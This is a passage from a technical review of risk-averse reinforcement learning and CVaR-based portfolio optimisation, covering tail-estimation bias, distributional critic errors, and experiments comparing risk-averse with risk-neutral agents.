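The result depends on how one fits the mixture. The standard method, maximum likelihood, picks the mixture that makes the recorded losses most probable. Ordinary losses mostly determine the fit because there are so many of them. In a test with a known mixture and records of 1,000 to 500,000 losses, the resulting corrections were still too small.

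The paper therefore proposes two "bias-aware" fits. One divides the record into groups, computes the entropic risk of each group, and adjusts the mixture until groups sampled from it show the same spread of risks. The other takes the largest loss in each group and chooses one normal component so that its largest draws match those losses. A second component keeps the overall mean correct. For CVaR, Sadana and colleagues describe a similar existing correction, which fits a standard extreme-value distribution to the losses above a threshold and removes the bias of that fit.

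These corrections can change a decision because the bias differs between candidates, whereas shrinking every estimate by the same factor cannot. In a larger insurance problem, the insurer guarded against errors in its data by planning for the worst distribution within some distance of the data. It chose that distance by testing the resulting contracts on held-out losses. Without correcting the bias in those tests, it could choose contracts with significantly higher risk on new data. With the correction, it charged higher and more accurate premiums.

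All these methods extrapolate from recorded losses. Several large losses can indicate that a larger one is possible, but the methods can't account for a kind of disaster that has left no trace in the data. A correction also removes only the average error. The random error remains and may grow, because the fitted tail is uncertain too.

### Choosing portfolios by their estimated tail

Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2009), in *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization*, directly tested what happens when an investor optimises an estimated CVaR. They simulated an investor who uses a record of monthly returns to divide money among five assets, choosing the portfolio with the lowest estimated CVaR. Because the returns were simulated, they could also compute the portfolio's true CVaR. For comparison, they used the same records to choose the portfolio with the lowest estimated variance.

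They simulated three markets, with assets based on five stock indices. In the first, returns follow a normal distribution. In the second, there is a 5% chance each month of a shock that hits all five assets together, with an exponentially distributed loss. In the third, the shock has a power-law tail with an index of 2.5. They repeated each experiment 50 times with fresh records of 50, 200 and 400 months.

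The table gives the lowest and highest results of the 50 runs. CVaR is shown as a monthly loss, in per cent of the money invested, so lower is better. "Perceived" is the investor's own estimate for the chosen portfolio.

| Market | Months of data | Lowest variance: true CVaR | Lowest CVaR: true CVaR | Lowest CVaR: perceived CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | 4.7–5.6 | 4.7–7.2 | 1.7–3.8 |
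| Normal | 400 | 4.6–4.7 | 4.6–5.6 | 3.8–5.0 |
| Exponential shocks | 50 | 23.0–23.9 | 22.0–111.2 | 1.9–47.1 |
| Exponential shocks | 400 | 23.4–23.8 | 21.9–28.8 | 12.4–34.4 |
| Power-law shocks | 50 | 9.9–21.5 | 10.4–27.6 | 2.6–6.9 |
| Power-law shocks | 400 | 9.8–15.8 | 9.9–11.8 | 5.6–9.5 |

With 50 months of data, minimising variance gave better true CVaRs than minimising CVaR itself, clearly in the first two markets and slightly in the third. The investor who minimised CVaR also underestimated the risk. In the normal market this happened in all 50 runs, with the highest perceived CVaR (3.8%) below the lowest true one (4.7%). The same was true in the power-law market, even with 400 months of data. Lim and colleagues found that estimates for portfolios they had not optimised understated the risk only slightly, so most of the error came from the optimisation.

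In the normal market, minimising variance works better because variance is a good substitute for CVaR and easier to estimate. The CVaR loss of a normal portfolio equals a fixed multiple of its standard deviation minus its average return, so portfolios with low variance tend to have low CVaR too. Variance is easier to estimate because the estimate uses every month of data. El Karoui and colleagues proved that, for a given average return, the two criteria select the same portfolio across a wider family of distributions, including some with heavy tails. They recommend minimising the estimated variance in such cases, even when the goal is to minimise CVaR. Variance plays the same role here as the mean did in the ten-option example.

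However, the experiment does not show a reversal, because the rival method was also risk-averse. A risk-neutral rival was not possible, because with unlimited short selling (selling borrowed assets), a larger bet on the asset with the best estimated mean always looks better. Estimated means were also unreliable. When the investor knew the true means and aimed for an average return of 0.4% a month in the normal market, minimising variance gave true CVaRs of 6.1% to 6.9%, compared with 6.2% to 9.4% for minimising CVaR. When the investor had to estimate the means from 50 months of data, the ranges widened to about 5% to 22% for both methods, and minimising variance lost its advantage.

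The test was also hard on CVaR. The level appears to have been 1% throughout, and 1% of 50 months is half a month. At that level the method just minimises the loss in the worst month on record. With more data it improved in all three markets, and in the power-law market it improved faster than the variance method. Its worst result there over the 50 runs was already better than the variance method's at 200 months (14.0% against 17.6%), and by a wider margin at 400 months. This is probably because a tail index of 2.5 also makes the sample variance very noisy. But 200 months is almost 17 years, and Lim and colleagues note that investors rarely use data more than five years old, because markets change.

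El Karoui and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten stocks, normal daily returns and a level of 5%, so a record of 250 days has 12.5 observations in the tail. For portfolios with an average return of 0.1% a day, the true CVaR still ranged from 1.3% to 4%. They propose excluding portfolios whose estimated mean or CVaR has a high sampling variance, which is a form of pessimism about uncertain estimates. In simulations with three models of returns, this exclusion brought the portfolios closer to the best attainable ones on average and made them less variable.

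In *Minimizing Shortfall*, Goldberg, Hayes and Mahmoud (2011) got better results for CVaR using much more data. They combined a market index with about ten "style factors", portfolios that track characteristics such as growth or low price relative to company value. They tested the method on data from the United States, Britain and Japan from 1985 to 2010. The daily records began in 1981, so each choice drew on at least four years of data, rescaled to current market conditions. Minimising CVaR generally gave higher returns than minimising variance.

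Most of the gain came from CVaR at 40%, which averages over most of the loss side of the distribution, rather than from the extreme tail. In American market crises, the average loss on the worst 5% of days was 3.00% for this method, 3.13% for minimum variance and 3.15% for minimising CVaR at 5%. Minimising CVaR at 5% targets those days directly, but it did no better on them than minimising variance.

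One reason may be that a wider tail takes less data to estimate. For normal returns, CVaR at 40% needs only about 1.5 times as many runs as the mean, compared with 6 times at 5%. Widening the tail therefore reduces estimation error with the same number of runs. But it also gives rare disasters less influence on the choice, so it helps only if moderately bad outcomes are a good guide to the worst ones.

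### An option that dominates by chance

Optimising CVaR can fail completely if one option happens to beat another in every recorded period. Suppose asset A returned 3% and 1% in two periods, and asset B returned 2% and −1%. An investor with 100 dollars could sell 10,000 dollars' worth of borrowed B and hold 10,100 dollars of A. This would have earned 103% in the first period and 201% in the second. A larger bet would have earned more in both periods, so the estimated worst case improves without limit as the bet grows. But the investor could be ruined if B beats A in the next period.

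*Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures* (Kondor and Varga-Haszonits, 2008) proves that every coherent risk measure, including CVaR, has this weakness. Two of the four conditions for coherence are that doubling a position doubles its risk and that the risk of combined positions never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. If asset A beats asset B throughout the sample, buying A and selling B never loses money in the sample, so the trade's estimated risk is negative. Adding this trade to any portfolio lowers the portfolio's estimated risk by at least an amount proportional to the trade's size, so the estimated risk has no minimum.

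Such accidents are more likely with many assets, because a combination of some can dominate a combination of others. If the investor minimises the single worst loss, the paper's formula gives the exact probability of an accident for a broad family of return distributions. The probability is 50% with two assets and two periods. It is still about 44% with 100 assets and 200 periods, but well below 1% with 100 assets and 250 periods.

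An agent that has to pick one action cannot take a negative amount of another, so it is more like an investor who may not sell short. Kondor and Varga-Haszonits point out that without short selling the estimated risk stays finite, but the investor still puts as much as the rules allow into whichever asset dominated the sample, and may switch completely with the next sample.

Optimisation gives poor results well before it breaks down. In *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, Caccioli, Kondor and Papp (2015) calculated how much data an investor needs, at different CVaR levels, to keep the true CVaR of the chosen portfolio within a given distance of the best possible value. For 100 assets with independent normal returns and a CVaR level of 2.5%, keeping the error to 10% requires 3,500 observations, or 14 years of daily data.

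An investor who knew that returns were normal, and had to estimate only their means and variances, would need 682 observations. Much of the data requirement therefore comes from not knowing the shape of the tail. In simulations with 50 assets and a stricter error of 5%, returns with a tail index of 3 required about 3.7 times as many observations as normal returns. All these figures assume unlimited short selling, which adds greatly to the instability, so a choice among a few fixed options should need less data.

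## How does a learned critic get the lower tail wrong?

The data requirements above apply to an agent that has a record of complete runs for each option, which a distributional critic rarely has. It learns from single steps, fills in the rest of each run with its own predictions, and uses one neural network for all situations and actions. This approach needs less data, but it adds errors on top of the ordinary sampling error, and several of them make the tail look better than it is.

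### How a distributional critic learns

The return from any point equals the next reward plus the return from the situation that follows. The distributional Bellman equation applies this to whole distributions:

Z(s, a) = R + γ · Z(s′, a′).

Here Z(s, a) is the random return after action a in situation s, R is the reward, and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The equals sign means both sides have the same distribution.

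One common design stores each distribution as a list of quantiles. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, use 100 of them, at levels of 0.5%, 1.5% and so on up to 99.5%. Training compares each stored quantile θ with target values y, which come from the right-hand side of the equation, and reduces the quantile regression loss

u · (τ − 1[u < 0]), with u = y − θ,

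where τ is the level of the quantile and 1[u < 0] equals 1 if the target lies below the estimate and 0 otherwise. A training step therefore raises θ by τ times the step size for each target above it, and lowers θ by 1 − τ times the step size for each target below it. These movements balance when a share τ of the targets lies below θ, which is the definition of the quantile.

Suppose a critic has five quantiles, at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%. The agent takes a step that costs one point and reaches a square where the critic predicts returns of −30, 8, 10, 11 and 12. Without discounting, the targets are −31, 7, 9, 10 and 11. If the current 10% quantile is −20, four targets lie above it and one below. With a step size of 1, the average change is

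(4 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.9) / 5 = −0.1,

so the estimate moves to −20.1. Repeated updates take it down to −31. A target of −310 would have caused exactly the same first update, because the loss gradient depends only on which side of the estimate a target falls.

To get CVaR at 5% from 100 quantiles, the agent averages the lowest five. This introduces a small error even when the quantiles are exact. In the maze, the guard's payments average about 76 points in the worst 5% of runs, but the five quantiles average only 74. With 20 quantiles, the agent uses only the lowest one, at the 2.5% level, which gives 67. Coarse quantiles make the tail look better whenever worse returns become steadily rarer, because the average over each slice of the tail is then worse than the quantile at its midpoint.

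An implicit quantile network, or IQN, takes the quantile level as an input instead of using fixed levels, so the agent can average the network's predictions at many random levels between 0 and 5%. But if training draws levels evenly from 0 to 100%, only one draw in a hundred falls in the lowest 1%.

### Errors in fitting the tail

A tail fitted to few samples usually looks too good, as it does in estimates from complete runs. Early in training, however, a low starting value can make the tail look too bad. With plain gradient steps, an estimate of the 0.5% quantile that starts below every possible return rises by only 0.005 times the step size per target, so it can stay too low for a long time. A critic that predicts costs underestimates danger at first if its predictions start near zero.

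A critic can also fit the return distribution well overall and still get the tail wrong. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) prove in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* that if the root mean square error over all quantiles is δ, the error in CVaR at level α is at most δ/√α. That is about 4.5δ at the 5% level and 10δ at the 1% level. The CVaR error reaches this bound when all the quantile error is in the tail and is constant across it. The bound does not indicate whether the critic overestimates or underestimates CVaR.

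Smoothing adds a bias whose direction depends on the shape of the tail. The plain loss has a kink at zero, so many implementations, including that of Keswani and colleagues, use the quantile Huber loss

|τ − 1[u < 0]| · h(u),

where h(u) is u²/2 for misses up to a threshold κ and grows in a straight line beyond it. In the squared part, the size of a miss matters as well as its side, and the best-fitting value is no longer the quantile. Statisticians call it an expectile.

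Suppose κ is so large that every miss falls in the squared part of the loss. The critic would then understate the tail risk of normal returns with a standard deviation of 1, putting CVaR at 5% about 1.5 below the mean when it is actually 2.06 below. It would overstate the tail risk of a run that loses one point with a probability of 1% and otherwise loses nothing, putting CVaR at 5% at about −0.36 when it is actually −0.2. Both biases nearly vanish when returns differ by many multiples of κ. Keswani and colleagues set κ to 1, which would matter little for returns in the hundreds but a great deal for returns rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

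Quantiles can also cross. A network that predicts the 15% and 25% quantiles separately may predict a lower value for the 25% quantile, which is impossible for a real distribution. Suppose a critic with ten quantiles predicts −34, −12 and −18 at the 5, 15 and 25% levels. CVaR at 20% is −23 if the agent averages the predictions at the two lowest levels, and −26 if it sorts the predictions first. Sorting can only lower the CVaR estimate or leave it unchanged. This helps if the 15% prediction was too high, but if the errors are random, sorting tends to select predictions that are too low, which makes the tail look worse than it is. None of the experiments below isolates the effect of crossing, so the usual direction of that effect is unknown.

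### Errors copied backwards

The targets contain the critic's own predictions, a practice called bootstrapping. An error near the end of a run therefore enters the targets for the step before it, and so on back to the start. Groom, Darvariu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard bound for a fixed policy. If each round of training fits its targets with an error of at most ε, then

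new error ≤ γ · old error + ε.

With γ = 0.99, an error of ε in each update can build up to 100ε, but only if the errors keep going in the same direction, because random errors partly cancel. If every update shifts the predictions up by 0.1 points, a prediction made fifty steps before the end is about 4 points too high.

The choice of the next action biases these errors. If the agent picks the a′ with the best estimated CVaR, it tends to pick actions whose tails were estimated too favorably (the optimizer's curse), so the tail of each target looks too good on average. A common precaution is to train two critics and use the lower prediction. Keswani and colleagues do this for reward, but they use only one critic for cost.

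Some critics have a further bias when the environment is random. Groom and colleagues study flow critics, which learn to turn random starting numbers into samples of the return. A dataset normally contains only one successor for each recorded step, and with such data their critic learns the average of the possible successors' quantiles. Suppose the guard is absent in 80% of cases, where the return is always 10, and present in the other 20%, where it is always −30. The average is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 at every quantile level, so the critic predicts a return of 2 with no variation, and its CVaR at 20% is 2 instead of −30. Groom and colleagues point out that drawing more samples per step doesn't help, because they all come from the same successor. Quantile regression avoids this bias because it pools the targets from different successors before estimating a quantile.

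### Actions outside the data

When the data don't contain an action, the critic extrapolates from similar actions and situations, and its predicted tail may be too good or too bad. But the agent selects the actions that look best, so the ones it takes will more often have predicted tails that are too good, as also happens with average returns.

The spread of a distributional critic's predictions represents chance in the returns, and nothing in training widens it for unfamiliar actions. If all the recorded actions had steady returns, the critic may well predict a steady return for an action that nobody has tried. Groom and colleagues warn that more expressive critics may encourage overconfidence in such predictions, but they did not measure tail errors outside the data. It is therefore unclear whether the critic's estimate of the lower tail is too high or too low before selection.

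### The best CVaR at every step

Even a critic with no tail error can lead to a dangerous policy. At each step, many risk-averse agents choose the action with the best CVaR for the rest of the run. Lim and Malik proved that this rule does not always find the policy with the best CVaR for the whole run.

One of their examples, with numbers filled in, is a game of at most two steps. In 80% of runs, the agent receives 100 points at the first step and the game ends. In the other 20%, it receives nothing at the first step and then chooses between a certain 5 points and a gamble that has an 80% chance of paying 100 points and otherwise pays nothing. The goal is to maximize CVaR at 10%.

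At the second step, the worst 10% of the gamble's outcomes all pay nothing, so the agent takes the 5 points. The worst 10% of all runs then return 5. If the agent gambled instead, only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of runs would return nothing, and the worst 10% would average

(4 × 0 + 6 × 100) / 10 = 60.

A risk-neutral agent does gamble, because an average of 80 points is more than 5. Its CVaR is therefore 60, against 5 for the agent that maximises CVaR at each step, so the reversal occurs even with a perfect critic.

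The stepwise agent applies the 10% level in the wrong place. Only 20% of runs reach the choice, so the worst 10% of all runs are the worst half of those that reach it. At a level of 50%, the gamble has a CVaR of 60, which is better than 5 points.

The same thing happens with less extreme numbers. Lim and Malik also tested a three-step task in which each step offers a choice between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a reward with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. Over the whole run, the more variable reward is better at CVaR levels above about 63%, because good and bad luck partly cancel across steps. For the last step alone, it is better only above about 83%, so between these levels the stepwise agent is too cautious at the last step.

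Lim and Malik give another counterexample to show that the rule also doesn't reliably optimise a different but sensible goal, a CVaR applied again at each step to the CVaR of what follows. In the Atari game *Asterix*, an agent that used the stepwise rule had a worse CVaR than a risk-neutral one.

Their remedy tracks the points collected so far. The agent sets a threshold at the 10% quantile of the whole run, subtracts each reward as it arrives, and chooses the action with the smallest expected shortfall below what remains of the threshold. In the two-step game, the threshold is 100. The gamble falls short by 0.2 × 100 = 20 points on average and the certain payment by 95, so the agent gambles. Lim and Malik proved that this works if the best policy is unique and depends only on the current situation, and if the critic already has the correct distributions for that policy. They left open whether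 training always leads to such a critic.

### Adjusting the level as the run goes on

Another approach tries to find the right level at each step, such as the 50% in the two-step game. This is possible for a fixed policy, because the CVaR of the whole run equals the worst value obtainable by dividing the bad runs among the situations the agent may reach, with a separate level for each. Chow and co-authors built an algorithm on this formula in 2015, and many others adopted it.

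*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the algorithm can fail when it also chooses the policy. In the paper's counterexample, the agent starts in situation A or B with equal probability. In B it receives 10 points. In A it can either receive nothing or accept a gamble with a 40% chance of losing 50 points and a 60% chance of winning 100. The CVaR level is 50%.

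If the agent refuses the gamble, the worst half of its runs return 0. If it accepts, the worst half consist of the losses and some of the runs through B, with an average of

(0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14.

The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the algorithm returns 4. It uses the best action for each way of dividing the bad runs between A and B, whereas a real policy has to use the same action for all of them. At the division that produces the 4, both actions look equally good in A, so an agent could choose the gamble and get −14.

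Choosing the action separately for each division can only raise the result, so this error never makes the estimated tail worse than the best achievable one. A finer grid of levels doesn't remove the error. Hau and colleagues note that it also affects published applications, including motion planning for automated vehicles. Methods that track the accumulated reward are unaffected.

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that sometimes no single policy based on the situation and the adjusted CVaR level can be best for every starting level. In its example, an agent that starts with a level of 25, 50 or 75% reaches the same situation with the same adjusted level of 50%, but needs a different action in each case.

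Hau and colleagues proved that a similar decomposition for quantiles, unlike the one for CVaR, finds the policy with the best quantile of the whole run. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) uses this result to improve algorithms that learn from the CVaR of complete runs. These algorithms avoid the stepwise error, but they learn only from the worst runs in each batch. Adding a quantile objective lets them learn from all the runs.

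### Tail error and the resulting policy

Groom and colleagues measured both the critic's accuracy and its agent's performance on the same task, whereas most papers report only one of the two. The task is a small problem in which an agent decides when to replace a machine, with the aim of maximising CVaR at 10%. The best policy has a CVaR of −18.50, and the risk-neutral policy has −20.08.

Groom and colleagues compared five critics. Two are older designs, IQN and C51, and C51 learns a probability for each of a fixed set of returns. The other three are flow critics. During training, an ordinary flow critic pairs its random starting numbers with target returns at random. The same starting number may get a high target in one update and a low one in the next, so the network learns something in between. FlowIQN, the critic they propose, sorts the starting numbers and the target returns and pairs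 them by rank. The lowest starting numbers then always lead to the lowest returns, so the agent can read the tail directly from them. The comparison also includes FlowIQN with the sorting switched off and everything else unchanged.

In the table, tail error is the average absolute error of the predicted quantiles below 10%, measured at the state where the agent makes its decision.

| Critic | Tail error | Runs that found the best policy | True CVaR at 10% |
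|---|---|---|---|
| C51 | 1.3 | 6 of 6 | −18.50 |
| IQN | 5.3 | 6 of 6 | −18.50 |
| FlowIQN | 7.8–8.3 | 5 of 6 | −18.55 |
| Value Flows | 8.6 | 5 of 6 | −18.61 |
| FlowIQN without sorting | 48.1–49.4 | 0 of 6 | −20.08 |

The critic with by far the largest tail error selected the risk-neutral policy in every run instead of the best one. Its risk aversion neither helped nor hurt, so this is not a reversal by the definition used here.

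The result also shows that a tail estimate can be quite wrong and still be good enough for choosing a policy. IQN's error was four times C51's, but both found the best policy every time.

A second experiment, with all of these critics except Value Flows, supports this, although it concerns the upper tail. The agent had to choose the action with the better 90% quantile. One action had a high and a low cluster of returns, and the other had a single cluster with a higher average. The action with two clusters was always correct. Without sorting, the flow critic blurred the clusters together and chose correctly only 12% of the time with its coarsest calculation and 57% with its finest. FlowIQN, IQN and C51 were always right. When Groom and colleagues gave both actions the same average and varied only the spread, even the unsorted critic was right at least 99% of the time, because it still misjudged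 the distributions but no longer by enough to change their order.

This is strong evidence that the sorting step caused the difference, because nothing else changed, but it is weaker evidence about tail errors in general. The machine problem is small, and its data contain many examples of each step, so the critics could learn from several successors. The measure of tail error also doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates, but blurred clusters suggest that the unsorted critic overestimated the lower tail, and its choice of the risk-neutral policy fits that explanation.

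### A destabilised cost critic

In safety tasks, agents often have to maximise reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit. The dangerous tail is then the upper one. The algorithm of Keswani and colleagues predicts the distribution of costs with an IQN and subtracts a penalty from the agent's objective:

penalty = λ · estimated CVaR of the cost.

The weight λ rises when the CVaR exceeds the limit and falls when it is below. WCSAC, an earlier algorithm, adjusts λ using the critic's own estimate of the CVaR. Suppose the limit is 25, the true CVaR is 40, and the critic estimates 20. λ then falls because the estimate is below the limit, even though the true CVaR is far above it. Keswani and colleagues therefore adjust λ using the costs of recent runs, which in this case would raise it. This corrects the strength of the penalty, but the agent still uses the critic's estimates to judge which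 actions are dangerous.

Keswani and colleagues' algorithm trains its reward critics with Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each update of the network's weights. The noise keeps the critics different from one another and helps the agent explore. In an ablation, a test that changes one part of a system at a time, they trained the cost critic with the same noise. They ran it on three simulated robots that incur a cost for every time step above a speed limit.

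The noisy cost critic learned less steadily. With a two-legged walker, returns fluctuated more, and the agent was not consistently safe late in training. With a running robot, the cost estimates swung more widely and took longer to settle. Keswani and colleagues attribute the constraint violations to inaccurate CVaR estimates, because tail quantiles must be fitted precisely and the noise disrupts that fitting.

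The explanation is plausible, but the ablation does not establish it. Keswani and colleagues did not compare the noisy critic's CVaR with the true one, so the direction of its error is unknown. The noise would also disturb a critic that predicts only the average cost. Because the ablation did not include an agent with such a critic, it cannot show whether risk aversion made the noise more harmful. The CVaR level was 50%, so the estimate covered the worse half of outcomes, not just rare disasters.

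Keswani and colleagues also derive a safety margin from their error bound. To keep the true CVaR below 25 at a level of 50% with a quantile error of 5, the agent would have to aim for an estimated CVaR of 25 − 5/√0.5, or about 18. They do not apply the margin, because computing the error requires the true distribution. Instead, they take the low training loss as a sign that the error is small. But the loss compares the critic's predictions with targets that are partly built from those predictions, so it can be low even when the same error has propagated back through the whole run.

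## Do risk-averse agents end up with worse tails than risk-neutral ones?

In most experiments that measure the true lower tail of both kinds of agent, the risk-averse agent has the better tail. There are clear exceptions, but a misestimated tail is the likely cause of only some of them.

### Learning from the worst runs

In the maze with the guard, the standard CVaR algorithm never learned the long, safe route. In each round of training, its agent makes 400 runs, and the algorithm learns from the 20 with the lowest returns. It changes the policy in the direction

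(1/αN) · Σ (R − q̂) · ∇ log p,

where the sum covers those 20 runs, α is 5% and N is 400. R is the return of a run, q̂ is the highest return among the 20, and p is the probability that the policy takes the actions of that run. A run far below q̂ makes its own actions much less likely, while a run exactly at q̂ has no effect.

Early in training, about 70% of runs took the short route and 10% took the long one. As the agent learned to avoid the guard, the share taking the long route rose to as much as 50%, but none of these runs were among the worst 20 in their batch. After about ten updates, the worst 20 in most batches were runs that reached neither the guard nor the target. They all returned −32, so R − q̂ was zero for all of them and the gradient vanished.

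Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and prove that it is very hard to escape. If a quarter of all runs share the lowest return, the chance that even one of the next million batches has fewer than 20 such runs is below one in ten million. The worst 5% of the algorithm's runs did return −32, so it did not misjudge the tail. It stopped learning because it never used the runs that did better.

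A distributional critic did not solve the problem. The table shows test results from the same maze for three versions of an agent that learns quantiles and for agents that learn directly from complete runs.

| Agent | Average | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Complete runs, risk-neutral | 4 | −63 |
| Complete runs, standard CVaR training | −32 | −32 |
| Distributional critic, risk-neutral | 3 | −73 |
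| Distributional critic, CVaR only when acting | −32 | −39 |
| Distributional critic, CVaR in training and when acting | −32 | −32 |
| Greenberg and colleagues' own method | 2 | −7 |

The agent that used CVaR only when acting had a critic trained for a risk-neutral policy, so the critic predicted returns as if the agent would go on to act in a risk-neutral way, which it did not. Greenberg and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour as noisy and seemingly meaningless. A run that avoids the guard can lose at most 32 points, so a CVaR of −39 means that this agent still lost points to the guard in some runs. Its average return was poor, but its tail was still 34 points better than that of the risk-neutral agent with the same kind of critic. The table doesn't show the spread over repeated trainings, so small differences mean little.

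Greenberg and colleagues' own method starts by learning from all runs and gradually narrows to the worst 5% over the first 80% of training. It also makes harsh guards more frequent during training, which requires some control over the training conditions. Neither change worked alone. The agent took the short route when trained with only gradual narrowing, and it stayed away from the target when trained with only more frequent harsh guards.

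The driving game, where standard CVaR training had a worse tail than risk-neutral training, fits the same pattern. The improved and standard methods both targeted CVaR at 1%, but the improved method's tail cost was 28% lower than that of either standard CVaR or risk-neutral training. It stayed farther behind the leading car and avoided the rare collisions that the risk-neutral agent had. The reversal therefore came from how the standard algorithm learned, not from the goal of a better tail.

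In a third task, standard CVaR training worked. An agent rents servers to handle user requests and is penalized for both the rent and the users' waiting time. Each run lasts an hour, and in about one run in 72, a sudden event doubles the rate of requests. The risk-neutral agent normally rented four servers and added more when requests peaked. The standard CVaR agent rented eight at all times.

Greenberg and colleagues report that their method cut the CVaR cost at 1% by 44% compared with the risk-neutral agent and by 17% compared with the standard CVaR agent. The standard CVaR agent's tail cost was therefore about a third lower than the risk-neutral agent's (0.56 / 0.83 = 0.67). By a similar calculation, its average cost was about 60% higher. Most of that extra cost was avoidable, since their method normally rented five servers and had an average cost only 7% above the risk-neutral agent's.

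### Switching risk aversion on and off

The clearest comparisons change only the objective. *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause, 2021) does this with ORAAC, an offline algorithm that imitates the recorded actions and then adjusts them to improve the estimated CVaR. The risk-neutral version adjusts them to improve the estimated average instead.

They tested both on three simulated robots: a running half-cheetah, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. The half-cheetah had a 10% chance of losing 70 points at each step above a speed threshold. The other two had a 10% chance of losing 30 or 50 points at each step when they leaned too far. The data came from either a partly trained policy ("medium") or a fully trained one ("expert").

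ORAAC had the better CVaR at 10% on all six datasets. With medium data, it scored 1,416 against 1,008 on the hopper, with a standard deviation of 28 for each, and 751 ± 154 against 31 ± 29 on the walker. The smallest gap was on the half-cheetah with expert data, at 595 ± 191 against 556 ± 263, which is too small to count as evidence.

However, ORAAC also had the better average on five of the six datasets. Since a risk-neutral agent aims to maximize the average, ORAAC's better tail may partly reflect better learning in general. Learning to avoid falls, for example, improves both the average and the tail, because a fall ends the run. BEAR, another risk-neutral algorithm, was a stronger rival on the walker with medium data, with a CVaR of 517 ± 66.

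The CVaR level used in training also mattered. Armengol Urpí and colleagues trained ORAAC for CVaR at either 10% or 25%, and measured it at 10% in both cases. Training at 25% gave better results on the half-cheetah but much worse results on the walker with expert data, where the CVaR of 670 ± 133 was below the risk-neutral version's 773 ± 55.

Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021), in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, made a similar comparison using CODAC, which lowers the predicted quantiles of actions that are rare in the data. One version maximises CVaR at 10% and the other the average. In two navigation tasks, a robot must reach a goal and risks a small chance of a large penalty if it crosses a marked zone. The remaining tasks use the three robots with random penalties, and "mixed" data contain everything the medium agent experienced during its training. All figures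 are averages over five training runs with different random seeds.

| Task | Risk-averse: average | Risk-neutral: average | Risk-averse: CVaR | Risk-neutral: CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, point robot | −6.1 | −8.6 | −14.7 | −52.0 |
| Navigation, four-legged robot | −456 | −433 | −687 | −847 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 335 | 338 | −27 | −41 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 396 | 348 | 239 | 149 |
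| Hopper, medium | 1,014 | 994 | 976 | 953 |
| Hopper, mixed | 1,551 | 1,484 | 1,450 | 1,458 |
| Walker, medium | 1,121 | 1,537 | 902 | 1,159 |
| Walker, mixed | 450 | 359 | 261 | 106 |

The risk-averse version has the better tail in six of the eight rows. In the first row, it never entered the dangerous zone, although the agent that collected the data had regularly crossed it. The result for the robots alone is less favourable than it looks in the table. Ma and colleagues say that the risk-averse version had the better CVaR on about half of the robot datasets when those from expert policies are included.

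### Where the risk-neutral agent had the better tail

The reversal is clearest for the walker with medium data, where risk aversion lowered the CVaR by 257 points and the average by 416. A standard conservative algorithm that predicts only average returns had a still higher CVaR, 1,344. The main results table omits the spread over the five seeds, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

Ma and colleagues suggest that maximising CVaR may make training unstable because CVaR estimates have a higher variance. They also think average and CVaR are highly correlated on these datasets, which would explain why the risk-neutral version often had a good tail. If the correlation is strong and the tail estimate is noisy, the estimated mean can be the better guide to the tail. But they did not measure the noise, and their explanation must also account for the walker with mixed data, where the same change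 of objective helped.

Ma and colleagues compared CODAC's predictions for the walker with results from actual runs and found that the predicted CVaR was too low, so a critic that was too optimistic about every action is an unlikely explanation. A critic that underestimates CVaR can still rank the actions incorrectly.

ORAAC's critic did much worse in a version of this check that used average returns and no random penalties. On the walker with mixed data, it predicted an average return of about 770,000, when the true average was 118. In the task with penalties on the same robot, ORAAC had a CVaR of −70, compared with 106 for risk-neutral CODAC. The two algorithms differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to the critic's error, but ORAAC's critic clearly could not have estimated the policy's risk accurately.

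Armengol Urpí and colleagues give a more direct example of an underestimated risk. A simulated car has to reach a goal quickly. It loses 10 points at each step, and each step above a speed limit carries a 20% chance of losing another 25. They compared a risk-neutral agent with two risk-averse ones. One, WCPG, models returns as normally distributed, and the other learns the whole distribution of returns.

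| Agent | Average | CVaR at 10% | Steps above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 79.8 ± 2.0 | 15.6 ± 4.4 | 13 |
| WCPG | 79.8 ± 1.3 | 15.8 ± 3.3 | 13 |
| Whole distribution | 48.0 ± 8.3 | 48.0 ± 8.3 | 0 |

WCPG drove at full power, like the risk-neutral agent. Armengol Urpí and colleagues explain that WCPG assumes returns are normally distributed, which led it to underestimate the variance of the fast policy's returns and so overestimate their CVaR.

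The shape of the normal distribution would have caused little error by itself. With 13 steps above the limit, the penalties have a standard deviation of

25 · √(13 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 36 points.

A normal distribution with this standard deviation and the measured average has a CVaR of 79.8 − 1.75 × 36, or about 17, which is close to the true CVaR. For the fast policy to look better than the slow one, its estimated standard deviation had to be below about 18, half the true value. The error was therefore in the estimated variance, unless WCPG never found the slower policy.

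WCPG and the risk-neutral agent had the same tail, so this is not a reversal. The offline version of WCPG did have a worse tail than the risk-neutral version of ORAAC on the hopper with medium data, with a CVaR of −87 ± 25 against 1,008 ± 28. But its average was only 69 and its runs ended after 100 of the possible 500 steps, so it had barely learned to hop. On the hopper with expert data, it had the better tail, at 720 ± 34 against 606 ± 31.

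### Keeping to familiar actions

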